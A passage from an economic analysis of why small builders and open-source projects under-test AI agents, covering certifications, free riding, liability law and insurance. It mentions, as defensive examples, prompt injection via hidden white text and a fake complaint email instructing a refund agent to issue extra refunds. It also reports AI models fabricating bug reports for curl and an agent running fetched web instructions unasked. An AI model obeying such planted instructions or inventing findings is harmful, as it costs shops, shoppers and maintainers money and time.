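For the refund company, an auditor might confirm that the founders encrypt the shops' data, review changes to their code and cut off a former employee's access. These precautions are useful because a stolen password could expose every shop's customers. But the agent could still obey an instruction hidden in white type. The founders could add a control that requires them to run 50 test emails before every release. The auditor could then confirm that they ran the tests, but wouldn't normally judge whether the emails were difficult enough.

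A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is more relevant because it covers how an organisation manages AI. But certification to it also covers only the company's processes, and the standard sets no limit on how often an agent may fail.

Staufer and colleagues found at least one compliance standard for 25 of the 30 agents, so these standards are far more common than published safety results. Browser Use lists SOC 2, but the index shows no safety evaluations or outside testing for it. HubSpot, which sells a tool for building business agents, lists several standards and names the firm that ran a penetration test, but doesn't publish the method or results.

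Many buyers also send sellers a security questionnaire, but the sellers describe themselves, often in a word or two. A founder who tried three prompt injection attacks one afternoon and a founder who ran 10,500 automated ones can both truthfully say that they test for prompt injection. A buyer would learn more by asking how many attacks the builder ran, which version of the agent was tested, how many attacks succeeded and what the builder changed afterwards.

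### A seal that attracted worse websites

A certificate can even be a bad sign. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied websites that paid TRUSTe to display its privacy seal. To judge the sites, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software automatically tested websites. The software signed up at each site with a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the site's downloads on an isolated computer and looked for spyware.

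Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% (50 of 924) of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by these measures, compared with 2.5% of those without one. Certified sites still did worse when Edelman allowed for popularity and type, or compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. But 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the applicants a certifier should least want are the most eager to apply. A dubious site has more to gain from looking respectable. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices and had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years.

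Responding to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes to qualify. But sites can improve and still be worse than those that never applied. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured spam and unwanted software, while TRUSTe's rules mostly concerned privacy. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

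A stricter seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with three untrustworthy sites out of 287. Edelman credits its more detailed checks on applicants. The evidence is weak, because 287 ordinary sites would include three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7% of the time by chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, BBBOnLine sites were estimated to be less trustworthy than others, though the difference isn't statistically significant. BBBOnLine's checks were also slow, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

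SOC 2 should be harder for a careless company to obtain than the TRUSTe seal was, because an accountant has to examine evidence. But the company pays the accountant, just as companies paid TRUSTe. Researchers could test whether SOC 2 has the same problem as the seal by running identical attacks on agents from builders with and without a report and comparing how many succeed.

### Doubts about the audits

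In 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the whistleblower also alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that some large technology companies appear to have accepted Delve's documents when reviewing suppliers. If the allegations are true and companies with security departments missed the fabrication, a shop owner has little chance of detecting it.

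The accountants' professional body, the AICPA, has concerns about the wider market. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* quotes an AICPA vice president as saying that some accounting firms rely too heavily on outside compliance platforms. One warning sign is a firm using the same risk assessment, sample sizes and tests for different clients. In May 2026 the AICPA advised the accountants who check other firms' work that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. When they see signs of trouble, they may compare about five.

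Buyers can do some checking themselves. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) tells them to examine a report's scope, the rigour of its tests and its findings. A buyer of an agent might first check whether the report covers the agent or only the company's office systems and customer database.

### When a buyer insists on evidence

Competition can improve safety if buyers refuse to purchase without proof. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*, describes how Scytale, a compliance company, used billboards at New York's Tech Week to warn startups that a potential customer had just asked for SOC 2 and they didn't have it. Scytale profits if startups believe this, so the campaign is weak evidence of how many deals startups lose this way. But at least some small firms do face such demands, such as Semmle, whose buyer asked for a penetration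 test.

A single large customer could change the refund company's decision. In the earlier example, testing would have saved the founders an expected $30,000 but cost them $55,000, mostly through delay. Suppose a retailer whose business is worth another $30,000 to the company will sign only if it sees the results of a red-team test. Testing is then worth $60,000, which is more than it costs, so the founders should do it. A rival makes the retailer's demand more credible, because the retailer can buy elsewhere if the founders refuse. Without a rival, the retailer might have to accept an untested agent or go without one.

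This works only if the buyer asks for evidence about the agent. If the retailer asks for SOC 2 instead, the founders have a reason to buy it, and the fee and weeks of preparation may come out of the money and time they had for testing. Competition would then produce more certificates without making the agent any harder to fool.

Demand for evidence is also likely to come from large buyers. Checking a seller's evidence is a fixed cost for the customer, just as testing is for the builder. If reading a SOC 2 report and questioning the seller takes a day and costs $400, a retailer spending $30,000 a year will hardly notice, but a shop paying $300 a month will spend more than a month's subscription. Small builders with small customers may therefore face the least pressure to provide evidence.

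### Guarantees and trials

Akerlof lists other ways to reassure buyers, including brand names, licences and guarantees. A brand name helps because customers can punish its owner by not buying again, but a new three-person company has no brand to lose. Governments license doctors and barbers, but a licence for agents would need an agreed test of competence.

A guarantee could help the founders more. Suppose they promise to repay each shop for the agent's mistakes, which cost $20 a month if the agent is tested and $220 if it isn't. The promise raises the monthly cost of supplying a tested agent from $375 to $395, and that of an untested one from $250 to $470. A careful builder could sell a guaranteed agent for $460, and a careless one couldn't match the offer without losing money. Price competition would then favour the tested agent, even if the shop never saw a test result.

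The company can keep this promise only if it has the money to pay, and it may close within six months. The promise also covers only the shop's losses, so a shopper whose address leaks would get nothing from it.

A shop can also run its own trial. It could give two competing agents thirty complaints that its staff have already settled, with payments switched off, and compare the decisions. In a few minutes, it could also write a fake complaint email with a hidden instruction to refund ten other orders. An agent that obeyed the instruction would fail the test, though passing this one test wouldn't prove that an agent was secure.

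## What open-source maintenance shows about untested software

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and use, usually for free. Someone who downloads a free agent has no seller to ask for test results or a guarantee. The developers can't undercut one another on price, and most lose no income when a user switches to another project. Yet adversarial tests are rare in popular open-source agents, and some of the most widely used free software has gone for years with hardly anyone testing it, so price competition can't be the only reason for untested releases.

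The people who maintain these projects often do it in their spare time. Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of businesses that use their code, surveyed more than 400 of them for its 2024 report and found that 60% were unpaid. On average, respondents spent 11% of their maintenance time on security, up from 4% in 2021. Tidelift has a commercial interest in showing that maintenance is underfunded.

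### Why users leave the testing to each other

The refund company's agent runs on a free framework that thousands of other builders also use. If one of them tests the framework and reports a fault, everyone benefits, including those who did nothing. Economists call it free riding when people enjoy such a benefit and leave the cost to others. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models it by giving each user a payoff of

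P(F) × v − c × x

Here x is the user's effort, c is the cost of each unit of effort, v is what the user gains if the system works, and P is the chance that it works. That chance depends on F, which combines everybody's efforts. Varian considers three ways of combining them.

In the **total effort** case, F is the sum of all the efforts. Suppose a free email library has a 20% chance of causing a serious failure this year, and each week of testing, by anyone, costs $5,000 and halves the remaining chance. (These figures are invented.) A failure would cost the refund company $60,000 and a larger company $120,000. The first week of testing would save the larger company $12,000 on average, the second $6,000, and the third only $3,000, so it tests for two weeks, which lowers the risk to 5%. A third week would save the refund company $1,500 on average, so the founders don't test, although they would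 have tested for a week if they were the library's only users.

The larger company can do better still if it publicly commits to doing no testing. The founders then do their one week of testing, which leaves a risk of 10%. The larger company's average loss is $12,000, compared with $16,000 when it did the testing itself. Varian shows that letting one party commit first never makes the system safer and sometimes makes it less safe.

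Having more users doesn't lead to more testing. If a hundred companies like the refund company use the library, still none would test it for more than a week, and once one has tested it for a week, the rest stop. Together they stand to lose $6 million, so seven weeks of testing would be worth paying for.

In the **weakest link** case, F is the smallest effort. Suppose the library loads add-ons by fifty authors, and each add-on can read the user's email, so a thief needs only one careless author. If care took every author the same effort and benefited them equally, they could settle on the best level of care, because anyone who skimped would lower their own security too. But authors differ, so safety falls to the level chosen by the one who gains least relative to the effort. Adding authors makes a very careless one more likely.

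In the **best shot** case, F is the largest effort any one party makes. If several companies scan the same code and the most powerful scanner finds everything the others would, the other scans are wasted. As in the total effort case, one party does all the work.

A shared agent library mixes the three. Finding ordinary bugs in its core depends mostly on total effort, since each extra tester tries something new. Add-ons and changes from outsiders create a weakest-link problem, because one bad contribution can expose every user.

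### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that programs use to encrypt internet traffic. On April 7, 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and private keys from computers running OpenSSL. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that the flaw exposed 24% to 55% of popular websites that encrypted their traffic.

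Free riding had left OpenSSL with no full-time developers, nearly 1,500 unresolved issues and about $2,000 a year in donations. More than a billion Android devices shipped in 2014 with OpenSSL as their default encryption library, and one cent per device from manufacturers would have raised $10 million.

After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, set up a fund that paid for two full-time developers and a security audit. Other donations paid for two more developers. Walden measured what changed.

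| Measure | Before Heartbleed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time developers | 0 | 4 |
| Code changes per month (estimated) | 46 | 169 |
| People contributing per month (estimated) | 7 | 21 |
| Unit tests, which check small pieces of code | 42 | 152 |
| Vulnerabilities reported per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–2016, then 7 in 2017–2019 |

Of the 91 flaws reported in OpenSSL from 2014 to 2016, 86 were in code written before Heartbleed. Only four a year had been reported earlier because few people were looking, so the rise in 2014 did not mean that OpenSSL had become much less secure. Walden concludes that counts of known vulnerabilities are a poor guide to a project's security.

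Some of the improvement came from measures that required few resources. In a clean-up that began in February 2015, the project cut about 12,000 program statements, a tenth of its code, which left less to test. The deleted code included support for obsolete computers and insecure old protocols. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to see what breaks it, also helped find vulnerabilities. Only 16 of OpenSSL's vulnerability reports include the technique used to find the flaw, and all 16 list fuzzing.

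OpenSSL comes close to the grant experiment described at the start, because money arrived and testing followed. But a great deal else arrived in the same months. Heartbleed made the project famous, and 554 people contributed code afterwards, compared with 51 before. It even brought rivals, because Google and the makers of the OpenBSD operating system each took a copy of OpenSSL's code and developed it separately. (Programmers call such a copy a fork.)

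Walden compares OpenSSL only with its own past, so the study can't show how much each change contributed. General activity rose at once, but the clean-up began ten months after Heartbleed, once the enlarged team had met, agreed on policies and planned the work. This delay is easier to explain by the hiring of paid staff than by alarm or rivalry, which were both strongest at the start.

### The xz backdoor

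xz Utils is a free compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. For years it depended on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. In June 2022, when people on the project's mailing list complained about slow progress, Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and pointed out that the work was an unpaid hobby. Some of the complainers urged him to hand over to somebody with more time.

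A contributor using the name Jia Tan had sent useful changes since 2021 and gradually gained the power to publish new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan released one containing a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on many Linux servers. Part of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached only a few versions of Linux, mostly test versions.

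Price competition played no part in the xz backdoor. People who presented themselves as users did press Collin for faster releases, but some of them may have been working with the attacker. More of the usual testing might not have helped, since it is designed to find mistakes and Jia Tan was hiding something on purpose. A second paid maintainer, with time to ask why a compression tool needed those odd files, would have had a better chance of catching it. The careful work other people put into Linux made no difference at this point, as expected in the weakest-link case.

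### Bugs that arrive faster than repairs

Maintainers now also have to deal with the flaws that cheap AI scans find in their code. The best-documented case is curl, a tool and library for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg founded it almost thirty years ago and works on it full-time. Stenberg (2026) estimates in *The pressure* that perhaps thirty billion copies are installed worldwide.

curl used to run a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws. In 2025 it began to attract large numbers of reports that AI models had made up, complete with functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. LWN, a news site covering Linux, describes what Stenberg tried. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts, and then shamed them publicly, which helped but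 not enough. The project stopped paying for reports at the start of February 2026.

For most of that month, curl took reports on GitHub, which hosts its code, and Stenberg (2026) counted only eight. Curl then returned to the HackerOne platform, still without offering money. Many reports followed, but Stenberg (2026) explained in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that this time they were mostly accurate. About 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, and many of the others were ordinary bugs.

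By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. According to Stenberg (2026), 18 reports arrived on a single day that month, as many as curl had received in two months two years earlier. For a stretch in October, about ten arrived each day. By mid-November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year.

curl is not an untested project. It runs automated tests and fuzzing continuously and has had five outside audits. Aisle, a company that searches code with AI, still found enough for 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year. Few were dangerous. As of May, curl had not published a high-severity flaw since October 2023. Even so, a builder who takes a well-kept library as proof that there is nothing left to find would be wrong.

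Help from AI companies can add to maintainers' workload. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl a report of 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) sorted them as follows in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| The maintainers' verdict | Findings (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these recommended replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. But 41 of the 45 findings identified something to fix, and eleven still needed fixing two weeks later. Stenberg notes that no user had run into most of these problems, and that the project may leave the programme if the findings remain so trivial.

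Assessing a report takes hours or days, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Ten reports a day, at only two hours each, would occupy two and a half people full-time. The slides quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Several people also run the same tools on curl and report the same flaws, so some of the searching is wasted, as in the best-shot case.

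An extension of Varian's model that adds an attacker fits the maintainers' position. The outcome depends on each side's cost of effort relative to what it stands to gain. If that ratio is lower for the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender can get by with moderate care. If it is lower for the attacker, the defender has to work at full capacity all the time. Volunteers earn little from a secure library, and AI has lowered the attacker's costs. curl's maintainers keep working through the reports because an attacker could find the same flaws.

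Keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready also protects users less than it used to. In an article summarised by InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can now turn scattered public clues into a working attack.

On October 26, 2026, curl's maintainers stopped keeping most vulnerability reports secret. They now handle those of low or medium severity in public, in the hope that more people will help, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Stenberg concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but the maintainers accepted that because they were close to exhaustion. One member of the security team had stepped down earlier that month, and the maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, have announced that they will stop in April 2027.

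Stenberg would like the companies that use curl to buy support contracts, which already pay for some of the team to work full-time, so that the project could hire more developers. He admits to envying projects that shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them, most obviously OpenSSL after Heartbleed, then received money and staff. A project that prevents such a bug doesn't get that help, so donors who respond mainly to disasters leave careful projects short of money.

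### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the most popular open-source agent, also began with one person. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). The agent, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, runs on its user's own computer and can read email, manage a calendar, control a browser and run commands. Users talk to it through ordinary chat apps. By August 26, 2026, it had about 388,000 stars, and GitHub calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history.

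Security companies examined the agent within weeks of its sudden success. When it had about 98,000 stars, OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* estimated from download counts that 300,000 to 400,000 people were using it. The estimate is rough because one person can download a program many times. OX Security found that the agent stored passwords and access keys in plain text, and that copies of a key could remain in up to five backup files after a user deleted it. The agent would also fetch instructions from a website and carry them out without asking its user.

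Some of the danger came from how people installed OpenClaw. *OpenClaw security 101* (Adversa AI, 2026) reports that Censys, which scans the internet for connected machines, saw the number of publicly reachable OpenClaw systems grow from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. It also describes a flaw that could give an attacker control of a user's machine after one click on a malicious link. FAUN.dev gives the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10 and reports that version 2026.1.29 fixed it.

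These companies sell security products, and alarming findings about a famous agent help them advertise. But Steinberger's own figures also show many faults. In a post on OpenClaw's website, he counts 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30, 2026, about twelve a day. The project rejected 746 as invalid and published 535, nearly five a day. Reports marked critical were the least reliable, since the maintainers rejected 95 of the 109. Many of those only described the agent's ability to run commands, which is an intended feature.

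Steinberger and a growing team fixed faults in how the agent checked users' identities, isolated risky commands and asked for approval. They moved functions out of the core into optional add-ons, so that a flaw in one would affect fewer people. They also changed how the agent handles passwords to keep them out of its prompts, logs and memory. Full tests of the agent at work now run on every proposed change; previously, someone had to run them on a laptop. Steinberger used to publish each version alone, but now a second person takes part and someone has to approve the release.

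Many users may never have received these repairs, because OX Security expected most early users to stay on the version they had first downloaded.

The maintainers told GitHub that some users also complained about repairs that tightened limits on which files the agent could touch. These OpenClaw users preferred a more permissive agent, much as drivers in New York rewarded garages that passed dirty cars, although the agent was free. A builder can therefore feel pressure to loosen safeguards even when no rival offers looser ones.

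Add-ons are a weakest-link problem for OpenClaw. According to Adversa AI, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish one in the project's online catalogue in early 2026. Automatic checks now flag suspicious add-ons, but of the more than 700 moderation cases the team closed in one month, about 460 were appeals from authors whose work the system had wrongly flagged. Contributors also copied other people's code changes to build a record of accepted work, because maintainers treated that record as a sign of trustworthiness. Jia Tan had earned trust in the xz project with genuine contributions, and an agent can now produce a convincing history much faster.

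### What hurried OpenClaw

Competition is a poor explanation for the early releases. According to OpenClaw's announcement of its foundation, Steinberger built the agent because he was annoyed that nothing like it existed. He was not selling anything, so he had no customers to lose to a competitor.

Lack of money isn't a good explanation either. When Steinberger announced in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, he wrote that people were asking how they could invest, and that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company but didn't want to run one. He had already spent 13 years building a business. He lacked staff, but investors' money could have paid for some.

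A better explanation is that the harm falls on other people. When OX Security sent Steinberger its findings, he answered that the agent was a preview and "a hobby", and that he would look into vulnerabilities once it was commercial or ready for serious use. A stolen password would harm the user, and a leaked email might hurt the person who had written it. Steinberger himself would have lost almost nothing from a failure, so even easy tests would not have been worth the effort to him.

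But the decision was probably less calculated than that. Steinberger wrote that he had never expected his "playground project" to cause such a stir. An experiment used only by its author needs little testing, and he may never have decided to release an untested agent to 300,000 people. Any small builder whose project unexpectedly succeeds can end up in this position, because the number of people at risk can grow a thousandfold while the tests stay the same.

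Testing improved once large organisations had a stake in the project. Nvidia contributed engineers' time, Tencent supplied full-time maintainers, and OpenAI donated money and a security scanner. OpenClaw became a non-profit foundation with its first full-time staff, six of them engineers. Steinberger writes that companies running the agent in their own businesses are now helping to secure it. Those companies would suffer from its failures, so they have less reason to free ride. As with OpenSSL, though, money, staff, fame and demanding users all arrived within a few months, so nobody can tell which improved the tests most.

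Competition over safety appeared quickly too. In February the founder of ai.com, who had bought that web address for $70 million, advertised an easy-to-use version of OpenClaw with stronger security. Willison (2026) observed that visitors to the site could only reserve a name, so they could not check the claim.

### Few rivals and little revenue

OpenSSL, xz and OpenClaw all reached huge numbers of people with too little checking and no price war, so software can go out untested even without competition between sellers. We can't conclude from these cases that competition is harmless, because most open-source projects lack revenue as well as rivals. A volunteer who skips the tests might run them if paid, and might skip them again if a funded competitor appeared.

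Open-source projects also compete for contributors, donors and attention, and anybody may copy their code. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a version of curl that somebody published in November 2026, rewritten in Rust at a stated cost of $8,600. Stenberg doubts that such copies matter much, because writing the code once was never the hard part.

curl and OpenSSL before Heartbleed make a closer comparison than most. Both were free, almost everyone depended on them, and most of the harm from a flaw would have fallen on people other than their maintainers. curl had a full-time founder and paying support customers, and it tested heavily, while OpenSSL had $2,000 a year and tested little. This suggests that money explains the difference in testing, but the character of curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, may matter as much. He writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that no law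 obliges the project to repair its flaws, and that ignoring them would betray its users.

Grants would allow a better study. Open-source projects can apply to a GitHub fund for money and security training. Researchers could compare projects that narrowly won a place with those that narrowly missed one, and measure how much of each project's code the tests covered a year later. Both groups would face much the same competition, so a difference in coverage would show the effect of the money and training. Researchers could also split the winners by how many similar projects were competing for the same users, to see whether a grant increases testing less where there are more competitors.

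## Who pays when an untested agent does harm

A grant can pay for tests, but a builder who won't have to pay for the harm its agent does may see no reason to run them. Courts are supposed to give builders that reason by making whoever causes harm compensate the victims. This works badly against small companies, which may not have enough money to pay.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it owns less than the damages it could owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a company has too little reason to be careful. A company with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, because either takes everything it has.

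Suppose a builder owns $500,000, and a serious failure of its agent would do $2.5 million of harm to other people. Testing would cut the chance of such a failure this year from 10% to 4% and would cost $55,000, including the delay. On average, testing would prevent $150,000 of harm (0.06 × $2.5 million). But the builder can lose at most $500,000, so testing saves the builder only $30,000 on average. That is less than the tests cost, so the builder skips them.

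This builder could afford the tests nine times over. Its small size matters because it limits how much the builder can lose. If an investor put in another $500,000 without mentioning safety, testing would protect $1 million and be worth $60,000 to the builder, so it would test. A price war would shrink the builder's savings and leave it with less reason to be careful.

Who pays also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The table shows the builder's average costs, assuming the law requires the $55,000 of testing.

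| Builder's assets | No testing, either rule | Testing, strict liability | Testing, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $240,000 | $24,000 | $64,600 | $55,000 |
| $500,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 | $55,000 |
| $600,000 | $60,000 | $79,000 | $55,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The builder needs about $917,000 in assets before it will test under strict liability, but only $550,000 under negligence. Shavell explains that negligence gives a stronger incentive because a careful company owes no damages. The refund company, which has $240,000, would not test under either rule. A court applying negligence must also decide how much testing is enough, and common practice offers little guidance because so few builders run adversarial tests.

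A builder's limited assets also slightly encourage testing. A failure would take all its money, including whatever it had saved by not testing, so tests cost it slightly less than their price. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this could in theory make a poor party too careful. In this example, the effect only lowers the threshold under strict liability from $917,000 to $880,000.

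Software makes the problem worse because a company with few assets can reach many people. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes young companies that sell AI legal help to thousands of users at low cost. A systematic error could do far more damage than such a company could pay for, and many of these companies also limit their liability in their terms of service.

### What Europe's product liability law covers

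The European Union has chosen strict liability for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament. Under an introductory clause reproduced by the legal website Lexaris, software counts as a product even if customers use it only over the internet. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

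The types of harm covered are narrower. Under the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, individuals can claim for death, injury, medically certified psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction of data. This excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Companies can't claim, and a purely financial loss or a breach of privacy isn't enough on its own.

The refund agent's most likely failures therefore fall outside the directive. A shop that pays out $80 by mistake isn't covered, because it is a business and its loss is financial. A shopper whose address leaks would have to rely on data protection law, which the directive leaves unchanged. The Instinct user with the cancelled flight and the $200 restaurant fee would probably have no claim under the directive either. The directive would cover an agent that wiped someone's family photos, but the owner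 might get no compensation if they could restore the photos from a backup for free.

Banks may not cover financial losses either. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

Where the directive does apply, it is strict with small builders:

- A builder can't limit its liability to an injured person by contract, and national law can't cap it.
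- A builder can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the fault, but courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available. A company that couldn't afford a red team gets no allowance for that.
- The builder's liability to the victim stays the same if a thief exploited the fault.
- If a builder fails to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
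- A builder that controls its product's updates remains liable for faults they introduce, and for failing to supply necessary security updates.

These rules raise the amount the refund company could owe without giving it more money to pay. If a liable company is insolvent, governments may compensate victims through a special fund. The fund would help the victims but would not give the founders a reason to test.

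The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which probably describes OpenClaw in its first months. But a company that builds a paid agent on a free framework is liable for the framework's faults as well as its own.

The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability act in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough.

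### Making a richer company pay

Shavell suggests extending liability to a party that has a relationship with the company that caused the harm. This reduces risk if that party has money to lose and some control over what the company does. For an agent, the obvious candidates are the model supplier and the business that uses the agent.

Under the directive, if a defective component makes a product defective, the victim can claim the whole amount from either the product's maker or the component's maker. A rented model appears to fit the definition of a component, though courts have yet to decide. But the component's maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. If the refund agent followed an instruction hidden in an email, the model's supplier could argue that the founders' design was at fault because it let the agent read strangers' emails and pay out money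 without approval.

A tougher law could make the supplier pay whatever the builder can't. If the builder with $500,000 had a serious failure, the supplier would owe the remaining $2 million, so a 10% chance of failure would cost the supplier $200,000 on average. No supplier would accept that risk for a customer who pays $300 a month. It would insist on tests, raise its price or drop the customer. Such a law would reach small builders, but it could also shut many of them out, including some whose agents do little harm.

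The shop is better able to reduce the risk, because it decides whether staff must approve refunds. But twenty small shops may be no more able to pay damages than the founders. A large retailer has more to lose and could demand test results, although it might accept a general security certificate instead.

The directive has a special rule for small software makers whose code goes into a larger company's product. The larger company can agree not to recover its costs from the small maker after paying a victim. The small maker then has less reason to test, and the larger company has more reason to check the software before using it. The victim can still sue either company.

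### Required tests and the firms they miss

A law can also require tests before a product goes on sale. This can work even on a company with nothing to lose, if an authority can keep the product off the market. Large fines alone won't make such a company test, because a €15 million fine threatens the refund company no more than a $240,000 fine.

A requirement that binds everyone also removes the advantage of skipping the tests. In the refund company's original calculation, the founders would have tested if they had no rival. A rival that had to test for just as long couldn't sign up their shops in the meantime, so the founders would be glad to test if they trusted the authorities to hold the rival to the same rule.

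Few of the rules in force in December 2026 require small agent builders to test before release. The AI Act's strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or credit scoring. A refund agent normally isn't high-risk, so its builder mainly has to tell people that they are dealing with AI. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as toys, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

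The same amendment widened the Act's concessions to smaller companies. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from an industry group that lobbied for the changes, lists simpler technical documents, a quality management system scaled to the company's size, and priority access to supervised test environments. Companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in turnover can now use these concessions. Most of them reduce paperwork and leave the safety duties in place.

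The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with security flaws in digital products. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn the authorities of a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting and 72 hours to send a fuller report, as Constantin describes. Most of the Act's other duties begin on December 11, 2027. The reporting duty doesn't require anyone to look for flaws before release, and a builder that doesn't monitor its agent may never learn it has anything to report. The Act governs products, not how a business deploys an agent, so a mistake in the permissions a shop gives its agent may fall outside it. The Act exempts free software that isn't supplied commercially, and it places lighter duties, without fines, on foundations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use.

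American state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, apply even less to small builders. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Their duties fall mainly on large developers, which in California and New York must have more than $500 million in annual revenue. At $300 a month per shop, the refund company would need about 139,000 shops to earn that much, and even then it would be exempt because it doesn't train a model. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028. These audits may make the founders' rented model safer, but they won't cover what the founders allow it to do.

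A builder's revenue and staff numbers are poor measures of how much harm its agent can do. OpenClaw had perhaps 300,000 users when it was still one man's hobby, and a threshold based on income or headcount would have exempted it. A rule based on what an agent can do, such as pay out money or read strangers' email, would match the danger more closely. It would also cover many more small builders, and someone would have to check that they complied.

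### What insurers cover

Liability insurance could pay the damages that a small company can't, but such a company has little reason to buy it. For the builder with $500,000 and an untested agent, full cover would cost at least $250,000 a year (10% of $2.5 million). Four-fifths of that premium would go toward damages the builder couldn't have paid itself.

Many companies already had some cover for AI losses without asking for it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that general liability, professional and cyber policies used to cover losses involving AI because their wording didn't exclude them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Their definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can create text, images or code, so it would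 include the model in the refund agent.

*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions of the AI exclusion. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes cover for injury and damage caused by a company's products or completed work. A lawyer quoted in the article has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

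Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies. These policies matter more to the refund company because they typically pay when a client loses money through a firm's mistake. But most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. The founders might therefore not find out whether they are insured until they make a claim.

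Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Their policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in. If a thief's hidden instruction made the refund agent send out a customer list, the founders could at least point to an attacker. But some insurers might not treat it as a cyber loss if the agent misread the refund policy and overpaid a hundred customers, because it would have used only the access the founders gave it.

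Claims Journal reports that Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell specialist policies against AI risks such as false output and poor performance. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that a startup called Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk.

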